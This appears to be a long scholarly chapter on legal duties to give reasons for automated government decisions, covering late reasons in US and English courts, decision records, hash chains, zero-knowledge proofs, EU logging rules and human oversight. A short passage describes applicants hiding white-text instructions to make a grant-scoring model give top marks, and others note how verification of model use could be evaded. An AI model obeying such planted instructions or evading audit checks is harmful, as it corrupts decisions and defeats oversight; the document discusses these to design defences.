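The American rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission, a financial regulator, was considering their plans to reorganise the company. The Commission accepted that they had bought openly and at a fair price, but it refused to let them convert these shares into stock of the new company, as other holders could, and made them surrender the shares at cost plus 4 per cent interest. The reason it gave was that courts had long forbidden people in positions of trust to trade in this way.

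The Commission had to concede that courts had not gone that far. It then offered the judges a different ground, that long experience had taught it how much control managers have over the timing of reorganisations. The Court thought the Commission might well have been able to act on that ground, but it judged the order only on the ground the Commission had actually used.

The judges did not apply this rule to lower courts. If a lower court reaches the right result for the wrong legal reason, an appeal court can supply the right reason and avoid a second hearing. But the Commission's order required a policy judgement that Congress had entrusted to the Commission, so the judges could not make it themselves. By the same logic, an agency whose model refused a licence on an unlawful ground should not be able to save the refusal by having its lawyers find a lawful ground in the file.

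Justice Black, dissenting, complained that the Court was only requiring the Commission to use more words. He had a point, since the Commission reconsidered, rewrote its rationale and reached the same result, which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld in 1947. The managers had gained only a four-year delay. But by then the commissioners had adopted the new reasoning themselves, and other companies could hold them to it.

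The U.S. Supreme Court described an agency's options more fully in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020). An agency whose reasons fall short may explain in more detail what it was thinking at the time, or it may make a new decision for new reasons. Nine months after her predecessor's decision, Secretary Nielsen chose to defend it rather than make a new one. Her reasons had little to do with her predecessor's, so the Court mostly disregarded them.

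An agency may announce a reason together with a decision even if it came up with the reason after deciding. US Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census and said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Justia's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a summary of the Supreme Court's judgment, sets out the evidence against this account. Ross had taken steps towards adding the question a week after he took office, with no thought of the Voting Rights Act. His staff then tried to get other agencies to request the data before settling on that rationale.

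According to SCOTUSblog's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court found that adding the citizenship question breached neither the Constitution's census clause nor the Census Act, but sent the matter back by five votes to four because the evidence did not match Ross's explanation. LexisNexis' *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'* (2019) reprints a passage in which the judges accepted that agencies typically may have unstated reasons as well as stated ones. In this case, however, the only stated reason seemed contrived.

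Justice Alito thought that judges had no authority to ask whether a minister's stated reasons were his real ones, as WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt* reports. That approach would work badly for automated decisions, even though motives are hard to prove and a census question yields the same data whatever the minister intended. If a court asked only whether a stated reason was lawful and plausible, an agency could keep generating reasons until one passed. The majority could tell that Ross's stated reason was not his real one because his department had left documents behind, but a program leaves comparable evidence only if someone has designed it to.

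### Late reasons in English courts

English judges look closely at how far a late reason departs from the original one. In January 1994 Westminster City Council refused to house Andrei Ermakov, saying he could reasonably have stayed in his accommodation in Greece. It did not accept that his family had suffered harassment. Ermakov took the council to court, and by June it had admitted that its reason was inaccurate. An official gave a fundamentally different reason in a sworn statement. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995), the Court of Appeal refused to let the council rely on the new reason and quashed the decision.

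Lord Justice Hutchison would allow an authority to explain an unclear phrase or restore a word left out by accident. He would not allow it to swap one reason for another, even if nobody doubted its honesty. People need to know the true reason to judge whether they can challenge a decision, and officials who could repair their letters in court would write them carelessly. Courts would also struggle to tell true reasons from second thoughts without cross-examining the officials. He confined this to the housing statute in question, which required the council to give its reasons when it announced its decision.

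Without such a statute, judges have more discretion. In *Nash v Chelsea College of Art and Design* (2001), heard in the England and Wales High Court, an art student had appealed against her second-year grades. A committee considered her case for a day and a half, then sent a letter about inconsistencies in some records that did not mention her main complaints. Three months later the head of the college, who had not sat on the committee, signed a second letter that addressed them. The judge assumed that lawyers had helped to draft it.

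He accepted the second letter anyway, after "considerable hesitation". The committee's chairman confirmed that it gave the true reasons, and it filled a gap without contradicting anything of substance in the first letter. The stakes were also low, since the grades could have had only a marginal effect on her degree. The judge listed other things a court should consider, such as the length of the delay and whether the late reasons were those of the whole committee. He said courts should be much more demanding in asylum cases and others that affect important human rights.

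Some of these tests work differently when software has made the decision. The judge was satisfied that three months had not dulled the chairman's memory. If an agency keeps the exact program and inputs, it may be able to rerun the case years later and get the same calculation, which would be better evidence than anyone's memory. An agency that has updated the program without keeping a copy has no evidence as good as the chairman's recollection.

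A later reason cannot clarify an earlier one if there was no earlier one. Michael Ellis, a Jamaican with two British children, had spent seven and a half years in the United Kingdom on temporary leave. Home Office policy was normally to grant permanent leave to someone in his position after six years. In March 2019 the Home Office gave him three more years of temporary leave without explaining why it had departed from its usual practice. Eight months later, after he had obtained permission to bring his case, it gave his criminal record as the reason.

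In the Upper Tribunal's *Ellis v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2020), the judge held that the March decision was unlawful and refused to let the later reason justify it. But he treated the November letter as a fresh, lawful decision. A statute required him to refuse Ellis any remedy because the outcome would very probably have been the same with proper reasons.

English and American judges allow much the same repair, a new decision with a new date. This is sensible in a single case, where making the parties start again would waste everyone's time. The repair may be too easy when software makes decisions in bulk. An agency that has sent 20,000 letters with defective reasons could issue 20,000 new decisions the following week without anyone reopening a file. In Ellis's case, the judge was confident about the outcome partly because the same official had decided twice. If a program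 issues both decisions, the second shows only that the agency ran the program again. A court would need to ask who reconsidered the case and on what evidence.

The date of the new decision also matters. If an agency began collecting a debt under the first decision, a new decision eight months later does not explain what entitled the agency to the money in the meantime.

### When no official had a reason

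These judges could all ask what the Commission, the Secretary or an art college committee had actually been thinking. But when a program decides a case by itself, no official has thought about that case.

If people wrote the program's rules, reasons from the time of the decision can still exist in two parts. The first is the officials' reasons for adopting the rule, which they should record when they adopt it. The second is a log of how the program applied the rule to the person affected. Together, they can explain a decision that depends on dates and sums about as well as an official's letter would.

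When a model learns its weights from data, there is a gap in the reasons given at the time. Analysts chose the past cases and the outcome to predict, but nobody at the agency decided that a late filing should count twice as much as a change of address. The agency can record why it chose to rely on the model, for example because it gave the right answer in 90 per cent of test cases. That is a genuine reason that existed at the time, but it would be the same for every applicant. Under a standard that the Upper Tribunal quotes from an earlier House of Lords case, reasons must let the reader see what the decision-maker concluded on the main issues in dispute. An applicant who argued that the post was late cannot learn from a test score what anyone concluded about her argument.

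A language model can fill this gap with a reason for each case. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale 2025), part of an Australian forum on Ng's book *Combatting the Code*, discusses such reasons. Its main example is a plan by Nevada's employment department to use a Google AI service in appeals over unemployment benefits. The software would read the hearing transcript and the documents, recommend a result and write the analysis. A human referee would then sign the ruling or revise it. The department expected this to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

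These reasons would be on time, specific to the case and possibly correct, but the referee who signed them might never have thought them through. At 250 words a minute, a referee can read about 1,250 words in five minutes, while an hour of testimony contains perhaps 9,000 words. Pasquale adds that American courts generally defer to the referee on the facts. If the referee signs a mistake about what a witness said, the claimant may not be able to get a court to correct it.

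Pasquale finds the best legal answer in *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about land that Aboriginal women considered sacred. A statute required the minister to consider what people had written to him about the land, but he relied on a summary. The judges held that he had to consider the documents himself. Justice Kiefel said that a minister who reads only a summary of the documents considers "someone else's view of them". On this approach, contemporaneous reasons are those an official forms after reading the central arguments, whoever or whatever drafts the text.

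He also argues that a language model cannot stand in for a law clerk, because it only predicts words and has no experience of the hardship a refusal may cause. The legal point does not depend on this claim, since it would apply equally to a minister with a brilliant human assistant. But *Tickner* rests on a statute that required a particular minister to consider particular documents, and a court need not read the same duty into every law on benefits or debts. Pasquale himself exempts sufficiently simple and unimportant decisions, such as a fine for a driver caught on camera running a red light, or an online application for a fishing licence.

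Pasquale's approach is expensive. He suggests that the state may need more responsible people if the current ones have too many cases to consider. Claimants who have already waited months would wait longer unless the legislature paid for extra referees. It is also difficult to check whether an official has really thought about a case. Pasquale cites the law professor Adam Samaha, who considered "thoughtfulness audits" but doubted that anyone could define rubber-stamping precisely enough to detect it. Samaha defends some rubber-stamping as a tolerable way to get decent decisions from overworked staff.

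### Reliability and the duty to give reasons

An agency might answer that none of this matters much if the system is right more often than its officials are. The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defend a general version of this idea, which they call "computational reliabilism". They argue that people can be justified in believing the output of a computation nobody can follow, as long as the process that produced it is reliable. Evidence of reliability can come from software tests, comparison with known results, expert knowledge and a history of successful use.

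Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, examines how far such trust should go. The track-record argument for complete deference is that if a system reliably outperforms you, you will be right more often if you adopt its answers outright than if you mix in your own judgement.

Suppose a system and an official each judge whether 100 claimants are eligible, and the system is right in 90 cases and the official in 80. If their errors are independent, they will disagree in 26 cases, and the system will be right in 18 of these and the official in 8. An official who always deferred to the system would be right 90 times. If she tossed a coin whenever they disagreed, she would be right 85 times, and if she always trusted herself, 80 times. If she could recognise the 8 cases in which only she was right, and deferred in the rest, she would be right 98 times.

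Lange rejects complete deference because nobody would then look for those 8 cases. A system with a good record can seem infallible, and it shows no hesitation when it is wrong. He proposes that users defer to a proven system by default unless the question is outside the area where people have tested it, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, an equally reliable expert or system disagrees, or the user has information that the system probably did not consider. He thinks few current systems meet the conditions even for default trust, although some narrow tools for reading medical images come close.

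Lange asks what a person should believe. A government also takes people's money, refuses them entry and locks them up, and several philosophers think it owes them more than accuracy. John Danaher warns that public decisions may lose their legitimacy if citizens cannot understand them or take part in them, even when the results are good. Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on people's interest in speaking up for themselves. A person who doesn't know the rules and how an institution has applied them cannot plan around its decisions or object to them effectively. Seth Lazar argues that those who hold power must be able to show the political community that they use it legitimately and within their authority, which they cannot do if they cannot explain their own tools.

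The best reply from those who put reliability first is that insisting on reasons can lead to more wrong decisions, which harm other people. If an agency with 100,000 claims replaced a system that errs in 10 per cent of cases with officials who err in 20 per cent, it would wrong another 10,000 people so that everyone could have an explanation. Officials' ability to give reasons also does not guarantee consistent decisions, since the American adjudicators whose inconsistency Ng describes could presumably all give them.

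Defenders of the duty to give reasons can answer that "right in 90 per cent of cases" assumes a disputed view of what counts as right. If it means the system agrees with past officials, it counts their mistakes as correct. If it means the system finds people who owe money, it leaves out the hardship the search may cause. Somebody chose the measure and should have to defend it in public. The 90 per cent is also an average, and a claimant with unusual circumstances has little reason to think it applies to her. And if Rudin is right about readable models, a benefits agency may seldom have to give up accuracy to give reasons.

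Reliability may also depend on explanation. Lange wants people to withhold trust when they have information the system did not consider. In a benefits case, the claimant usually has that information, but she won't know to send it unless the agency tells her what information it relied on.

An opaque but reliable model is easiest to defend when it only chooses which files an official opens. If the official then finds a payslip that proves the debt, the payslip is the reason for the decision, and the official can show it to the claimant. Being selected still places a burden on people, so the agency should be able to justify how it measures the model's success. A model is much harder to defend when its score is itself the reason for taking someone's money or freedom.

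### How much a good outcome proves

Supporters of an opaque system may point to cases in which it overruled officials and turned out to be right. How much such cases prove can be calculated, under some assumptions. Suppose you think it equally likely that the system beats the officials and that it does not. If it does, its overrides prove right 70 per cent of the time, and if it does not, 50 per cent. After one successful override, the probability that the system beats the officials is:

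(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.35 / 0.60 ≈ 58%

One success, however spectacular, has moved you only from 50 to 58 per cent, because a system no better than the officials would also have succeeded half the time. The same calculation gives these results for longer records, if the cases are independent of one another:

| Overrides that proved right | Probability that the system beats the officials |
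|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 58% |
| 5 of 5 | 84% |
| 4 of 5 | 70% |
| 3 of 5 | 50% |

Three successes in five overrides leave the probability that the system beats the officials almost unchanged from 50 per cent. The failures therefore matter as much as the successes, but an agency has an incentive to publicise only the successes. Suppose it has made a hundred overrides and reports five that went well. It could have found five good ones whether or not the system beats the officials, so the probability stays at 50 per cent. If the agency had counted all hundred, 65 successes would have raised the probability to about 98 per cent, and 55 would have lowered it to about 1 per cent.

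The calculation also assumes that someone can tell which overrides were right. If the system refuses a visa that an official would have granted, nobody learns whether the traveller would have broken the rules. A paid debt may look like a success, but the person may have paid only because she could no longer find her old payslips. Also, if a program applies the same faulty rule to 20,000 people, their cases amount to a single test of the rule.

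Some systems will never build up a useful record. Suppose a missile-warning system irreversibly overrules its officers once every ten years. Five overrides would take fifty years, and the state would have replaced the software several times by then. If the crew shoots down the object, they may never learn where it was heading. Engineers can simulate thousands of attacks, but the results apply to a real attack only if it resembles those they thought to simulate.

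## Records from which a decision can be reconstructed

An agency that cannot point to a long run of good outcomes has to defend a decision with what it recorded at the time. A decision record consists of the inputs, rules, model version, output and human actions for one decision. It is complete enough if someone who was not involved can rerun or follow the decision months later without asking the agency what happened.

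### What the record has to contain

For the invented benefits agency, a usable record would look something like this:

| Item | Entry for the flagged applicant | Problem if the agency leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as they stood | Two late filings and three address changes, with the source of each | A later correction to the database changes the score |
| Rule or model version | Version 4: 2 points per late filing, 1 per address change | An investigator applies today's weights |
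| Settings | Flag at 6 or more | Nobody can tell why a 7 led to a flag |
| Output | Score of 7, flagged on 3 March at 10:05 | Nobody can tell whether a rerun matches |
| Official's action | Opened the file at 10:14, checked the filing dates, confirmed at 10:22 | Nobody can tell whether an official looked at the case |

The agency must also keep a copy of the program itself, not only its version number.

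When a decision is based on documents, the records also need to identify the versions the system used. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) sets out a design for public funding bodies that use a language model to score proposals. Applicants might hide instructions in their files, such as white text telling the model to give top marks, so the agency first strips out hidden content. It then records hashes of the original file and the cleaned text, and a list of anything suspicious it found. A hash is a short string computed from a file that changes if anyone alters even one character, so an auditor can check whether the agency scored the proposal that the applicant sent. A human panel makes the funding decision, which the agency records separately, along with any disagreement with the model's scores.

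Someone has to keep the documents as well as their hashes if an agency is to rerun a case. The agency can use a hash to confirm that a copy is genuine, but nobody can reconstruct a long document from its hash.

### Why a rerun may give a different answer

The same program may give the same applicant a different result if the database it reads has changed. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes one remedy, capturing the program's whole environment so that an analyst can replay it, but calls this unwieldy. For a points rule, copying the few values the program read is enough.

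Large language models are harder to rerun. They usually choose each token, a word or part of a word, partly at random, so the agency has to store the number that started the random sequence. Even then the output may differ, because computers round numbers when adding them. If a computer keeps three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. According to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a language model's results can change with the order of such additions and with the other requests processed at the same time. One different token then changes all the text that follows. A rerun that produces a different recommendation therefore doesn't prove that the agency falsified its record, but it doesn't clear the agency either.

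Solberg avoids the problem by converting the model to whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same answer every time. But the converted version of Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available model with 32 billion parameters, ranked the same next token first as the original at only 86.3 per cent of positions. Two newer models lost less than two percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic after conversion. An agency that wants exact reruns would have to use the converted version from the start, since it cannot use that version later to check what the ordinary one did.

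### Making alterations visible

Kroll and colleagues warn that logs are ordinary files, which someone can rewrite to describe events that never happened. Hash chains make such changes detectable. The agency hashes each record together with the hash of the previous record:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ joins the two end to end, and H is the hash function. A toy version of H that can be checked by hand multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the new debt, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The chain starts from 0.

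| Record | Original debt | Original hash | Debt after alteration | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $420 | 420 | $420 | 420 |
| 2 | $180 | 239 | $810 | 869 |
| 3 | $650 | 83 | $650 | 670 |

Changing the second debt from $180 to $810 changes the third hash as well, although the third record is the same. Anyone who had noted the original last hash, 83, would know that someone had altered the log. But the agency could recompute the whole chain and present the new last hash, 670, as the original. It therefore has to give its latest hash regularly to an outside body it does not control, such as a court or a public register.

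The toy function is easy to cheat, because changing the second debt to $1,177 gives 239 again. Real hash functions produce numbers with about 77 digits, and nobody knows how to find two inputs that give the same number. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proves that this property protects the whole chain. Suppose two different logs of the same length end in the same hash. Anyone comparing them backwards from the end must reach a step where the inputs differ but the hashes match, which is the kind of pair nobody knows how to find.

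Hash chains take very little computing time. Kao, whose company has applied for patents on parts of its system, measured about 28 microseconds to hash and sign one record on a single processor core. At that rate, hashing and signing one record for each of 20,000 debt letters would take just over half a second.

A hash chain does not detect a record that was false when it was entered. If a clerk enters the wrong filing date, the chain will preserve the wrong date. It also does not reveal a decision that the agency never entered. The agency could even keep two chains and show one to the court and the other to parliament.

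Giving each person a receipt makes missing records easier to detect. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that signs a receipt for every decision and numbers the records so that gaps show. If a debt letter included such a receipt, the recipient could demand the matching record. This would not help anyone who never got a receipt, and Beshane accepts that an operator could still keep two versions of the records unless outsiders compare them.

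Beshane also measured how much the prototype slows down when it waits for the record to reach permanent storage before announcing a decision. Without that wait, a power cut can leave a decision with no evidence behind it. On one desktop processor, the prototype handled about 27,000 requests a second without waiting and about 240 with the wait, and the typical delay rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. Even the slower setting could record 20,000 letters in under a minute and a half, and 16 milliseconds is little even for a missile crew with a minute to decide. These results come from a single machine applying a simple text filter, and Beshane admits that the prototype of an earlier version did not reproduce its published performance.

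### Commitments and the visa lottery

An agency can also use a hash to fix a secret value before revealing it, which cryptographers call a commitment. The agency joins the value to a long random number, publishes the hash of the two, and later reveals both so that anyone can recompute the hash. The random number prevents outsiders from finding the value by trying likely ones, and the agency cannot switch to another value without producing a mismatch.

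The computer scientist Ed Felten, one of Kroll's co-authors, explained its use with an airport checkpoint example, quoted in Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012). In the morning, the security agency commits to a secret number, say 417. Officials then roll dice in public and get, say, 5. A published formula uses the sum, 422, and a traveller's name to determine whether to search that traveller. In the evening, the agency reveals 417, and travellers can check their own results. If the agency chose the sum by itself, it could try different numbers until the formula picked someone it wanted to search. If it used only the dice, a smuggler could work out the result before reaching the checkpoint.

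Kroll and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the US diversity visa lottery, which allocates a limited number of visas at random. The organisers must not be able to control or predict the result, or to repeat the draw until they like it. Computers make repetition much easier, because a program can run thousands or millions of draws in minutes, while a tumbler of balls yields only a few an hour. An applicant who loses cannot tell whether the draw was rigged, since an honest draw could have produced any set of winners. Applicants may also not notice honest mistakes. In 2011 the State Department cancelled the lottery's results after finding that a programming error had favoured people who applied in the first two days.

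Kroll and colleagues propose redesigning the lottery with cryptographic tools. Under Felten's method, the State Department could commit to its program, a secret number and the list of entries before rolling dice in public. If it didn't commit to the list, it could add a favoured applicant in a winning position after seeing the dice. But applicants could not check the whole draw unless the department revealed the list, which contains personal data.

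### Proving that a secret rule was applied

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose the benefits agency has a good reason to keep its weights secret. It publishes c, a commitment to a weight a for late filings, a weight b for address changes and a threshold t. It then sends the flagged applicant a proof of this statement:

there are numbers a, b, t and s such that H(a ‖ b ‖ t ‖ s) = c and 2a + 3b ≥ t

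Here s is the random number in the commitment, and 2 and 3 are the numbers of her late filings and address changes. Other applicants receive proofs that refer to the same c, so the agency cannot have used a harsher rule for her. Kroll and colleagues call this procedural regularity, which also requires the agency to fix the rule before it knows whom the rule will affect. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, the abstract of a talk by Kroll, proposes logs that let the public check every decision for procedural regularity.

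To make such a proof, a program typically turns the calculation into additions and multiplications, encodes every intermediate value in a polynomial and commits to that polynomial. The person checking the proof then asks for the polynomial's value at a few random points. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points, so if each point is chosen from two billion, a false polynomial has at most a one in two million chance of matching the true one at that point. Random terms added to the polynomial keep these values from revealing the weights.

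The applicant now knows that the agency applied the same rule to everybody, but not what the rule was. She cannot argue that counting address changes is unlawful if she does not know that the agency counts them. Like the trace of a rule-based program, the proof also does not show whether her two filings were actually late. Secrecy is easier to defend when an agency chooses whom to investigate than when it decides what someone owes, because tax evaders could plan around a published rule for choosing investigations.

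For small models, these proofs are slow but practical. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), proving one result took 0.4 to 0.6 seconds for a model with 110 parameters and 0.7 seconds for a small neural network with 7,800 parameters. Running the models took a few millionths of a second, so the proofs took roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times as long. Even so, one desktop computer could prove 20,000 results from the neural network in about four hours.

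Such proofs apply to a rounded version of the model. Scaramuzza and colleagues put the rounding error at up to 0.1 per cent, enough to move someone across a threshold if her score is very close to it. They also point out that an agency could prove results for the approved model while using a different one for its real decisions. They compare this to Volkswagen's cars, whose software behaved differently during emissions tests.

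### Language models

In April 2026 Bicakci judged that proofs still required too much computation for language models with tens of billions of parameters, and based the grant design on special hardware instead. The processor runs the model in an isolated area of memory, hashes the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key from its manufacturer. An auditor compares these hashes with a list of approved versions that the agency published beforehand. Bicakci gives no measured costs for the design. It requires everyone to trust the chip maker, and if the agency maintains the list, the agency has a conflict of interest. The auditor can confirm that the approved model used the approved scoring criteria, but not whether the model or the criteria were good.

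Proofs have since become much faster. An older system took 388 seconds to prove one run of a seven-billion-parameter model, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving 16 tokens from GPT-2 Large, a much smaller model from 2019, took almost nine minutes on ordinary processors. Solberg, who works for a company that develops such systems, reports proving 4,096 tokens from the converted 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. This took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and cost about 6.4 cents. At that rate, four graphics processors could prove 20,000 decisions of that length a week for about $1,300. A file of 16,384 tokens, perhaps 12,000 words, took 398 seconds.

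These figures apply to an open model that the agency runs in its whole-number version. Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and he estimates that after about 20,000 of them, or one week of debt letters, an outsider could recover a secret model's weights. He describes a competing system, Anthropic's FlashProve, which hides the weights of a 400-billion-parameter model but handles only 1,024 tokens at a time and by default proves only one token of the answer.

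FlashProve also proves a whole-number substitute for the model's computation, whereas commercial suppliers generally run the ordinary version. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) is meant to close this gap by checking random samples of the computation the supplier actually performed. At the default settings, a supplier could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. The proof took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. An agency that sends its files to a commercial model therefore has no practical way yet to prove exactly what the model did.

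### The EU's logging duties

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires much less than this. Under Article 12, systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used for public benefits, visas and policing, must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs that it controls. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, such as a benefits agency. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and visas, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

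Six months may be too short for a dispute. The average American claimant in 2017 waited 605 days for a hearing, and an agency that kept its logs for only the six-month minimum would have deleted them more than a year before the hearing. Article 12 mainly concerns detecting risks and monitoring performance. It does not require hash chains, and for most systems it does not list what each record must contain. The Act's recitals exclude software that only follows rules written by people, so the logging duties would probably not cover a debt calculator like Australia's. The Act also does not apply to systems that states use only for military purposes.

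### Privacy and secrecy

A record complete enough to rerun a benefits decision may contain a person's income, illnesses and past addresses. EU data protection law generally requires agencies to delete personal data they no longer need, but deleting a record from a hash chain breaks the chain. Agencies can store the data separately and put only a hash in the chain, so that they can delete the data without breaking the chain.

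A plain hash may not protect the person, because, as Beshane warns, hashing does not hide information that is easy to guess. There are only about 36,500 possible birth dates in a century, and a computer can hash them all in well under a second to find the match. Adding a long random number before hashing prevents this if the agency keeps the number secret and deletes it along with the data. The length of a record can also reveal something, since a long one may contain medical notes, so Kao makes all hashed records the same length. Nobody can reconstruct the decision once the agency has deleted the data, so the agency should keep the data at least until the time for appeals has run out.

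Commitments can also help when the state has to keep the decision itself secret. American judges approve surveillance orders that the targets must not know about. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* proposes that judges, police and companies publish commitments to each surveillance action and prove in zero knowledge that they behaved consistently. They could also jointly compute statistics for the public without revealing individual cases.

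A border authority that refuses a visa on an informant's word could seal its reason and publish a cryptographic commitment to it on the day of the refusal. When the authority opens the file years later, the applicant could check that nobody had replaced the original reason with a better one. Until then, she could not correct a mistake in it.

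## Human approval before a decision takes effect

Records help people find a mistake after it has done harm. To catch mistakes earlier, many governments require human approval, which means an automated output cannot take effect until an official approves it. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies that call for people to oversee algorithms. He thinks most of them expect something that people cannot reliably do. In some cases officials have overseen algorithms rather well, and much seems to depend on the conditions in which they work.

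### Approving, watching and reviewing totals

If an agency requires approval of each decision, a debt letter does not go out until an official approves it. The agency may instead send letters automatically while an official watches and can stop any of them. Writers on military and aviation systems call this "human on the loop". *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) explains that the phrase usually describes someone who could intervene but does not have to. An agency may also leave individual cases entirely to the software, while officials set goals, such as a limit on false debts, and check the totals every month.

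The choice between requiring approval and allowing only a veto matters most when officials run out of time. A letter that needs approval waits until an official reads it, but one that officials can only veto goes out unread, so a staff shortage causes delays under approval and errors under a veto. Delay does little harm to someone who may owe a debt, so approval is the safer choice there. It is less clearly safer for someone waiting for her first benefit payment, who might prefer a quick decision that is occasionally wrong. Officials who review only totals can keep up with any number of cases, but false debts may stay within their limit even when most fall on people who have recently moved.

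Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that organisations usually need several layers of oversight. Someone should be able to correct a single output before it does harm, and someone else should look at results over days or weeks. A caseworker who reads forty files a day is unlikely to notice that the software refuses women slightly more often than men, while an analyst can't tell from monthly figures alone that one woman's payslip is missing.

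Wilson and colleagues object to the phrase "human in the loop" because it can describe almost any form of human involvement. They call using it to reassure the public "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They would rather ask what the person can see, when she can intervene and whether her intervention has any effect.

### What a reviewer needs

An official can refuse a bad recommendation only if she has time to look for the fault, evidence that would reveal it, enough knowledge to recognise it and the authority to say no. She must also be able to say no without suffering for it.

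More time helps a reviewing official only if she has evidence that could reveal a mistake. If a clerk's typing error made a benefits applicant's filing look late, an official who sees only the software's score and the recorded dates will agree with the software however long she looks. To find the error, she needs to see the postmark or call the applicant.

Reviewing a system's decisions can require considerable knowledge. Green points out that agencies adopt these systems because they outperform staff in some respect, then ask the same staff to catch the systems' mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is right may be harder than making one. Officials are probably most useful when they know something about the case that the software does not, and whether they do depends on the evidence they receive.

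Gaube and colleagues say that an overseer must understand when to act and have enough control to do so. They warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

The penalty for refusing may be small and unintended. Green mentions that Allegheny County requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval when staff override its child-welfare score. A UK Home Office tool for immigration cases reportedly asks officers for reasons only when they reject its advice. If an official has 84 seconds for each file and needs ten minutes to write up a refusal, every refusal takes the time of seven other files. She will soon refuse only in flagrant cases. Such rules have a purpose, because officials also reject good advice for bad reasons. An agency could keep that protection and reduce the imbalance by also asking for reasons for a random selection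 of approvals.

### How much time each case can get

If *k* reviewers handle λ cases an hour, each case gets on average at most *k*/λ hours of one reviewer's time. Ten reviewers handling 1,200 cases an hour have 10/1,200 of an hour, or 30 seconds, for each case, assuming they take no breaks and make no telephone calls.

If a proper review takes five minutes, ten reviewers can complete 120 an hour. When the software produces 1,200 cases an hour, the other 1,080 join a queue. Each seven-hour day adds 7,560 cases to the queue, which is nine days of work for the reviewers. After five days, 37,800 cases are waiting, and a new case will wait 45 working days.

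Queues can become long even when reviewers have enough time on average, because cases do not arrive evenly. For one reviewer, a standard formula gives:

average wait = λ / (μ × (μ − λ))

Here μ is the number of cases she can review in an hour. The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and that some take much longer than others. With reviews of five minutes on average, μ is 12:

| Cases arriving per hour | Share of her time they take up | Average wait before review |
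|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes |
| 9 | 75% | 15 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 55 minutes |
| 11.5 | 96% | 115 minutes |

At 12 cases an hour, the queue would keep growing. An agency that wants careful and prompt reviews must therefore pay for reviewers who are idle for part of the day, which is hard to defend in a budget.

When the queue of cases awaiting review grows too long, the agency can slow down the software, hire more reviewers or spend less time on each case. Slowing the software defeats the purpose of buying it, and hiring takes months. Cutting each review from five minutes to 30 seconds immediately lets the same staff review ten times as many cases. Claimants and ministers complain about a backlog, but nobody outside the office can see that an official has only skimmed a file. Managers don't have to tell anyone to skim, since a daily target of 300 files has the same effect.

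### Whether people follow the software

A reviewer with plenty of time may still rely too much on the software, a tendency called automation bias. It can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the software gave no warning. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output.

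Some experiments on public-sector decisions have not found that people defer more to algorithms than to human experts. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance along with other evidence that contradicted it. Those given an algorithm's prediction were no more inclined to follow it than those given a human expert's. In a second experiment, participants tended to follow advice that predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and the source of the advice again made no significant difference. When the researchers repeated the study with Dutch civil servants, they found neither greater deference to algorithms nor a tendency to follow advice that matched the stereotype. They suggested that a recent scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits had made officials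 more careful.

These experiments compared trust in software with trust in a human expert. People who trust both too much would show no automation bias by that measure, but they would still approve wrong decisions.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just Like I Thought*, found that street-level bureaucrats, the officials who apply policy to individual members of the public, trust AI recommendations that confirm their own professional judgement. These officials might catch errors they would not have made themselves, but they would miss errors they share with the software. Shared errors are likely to be common if the software learned from past officials' decisions.

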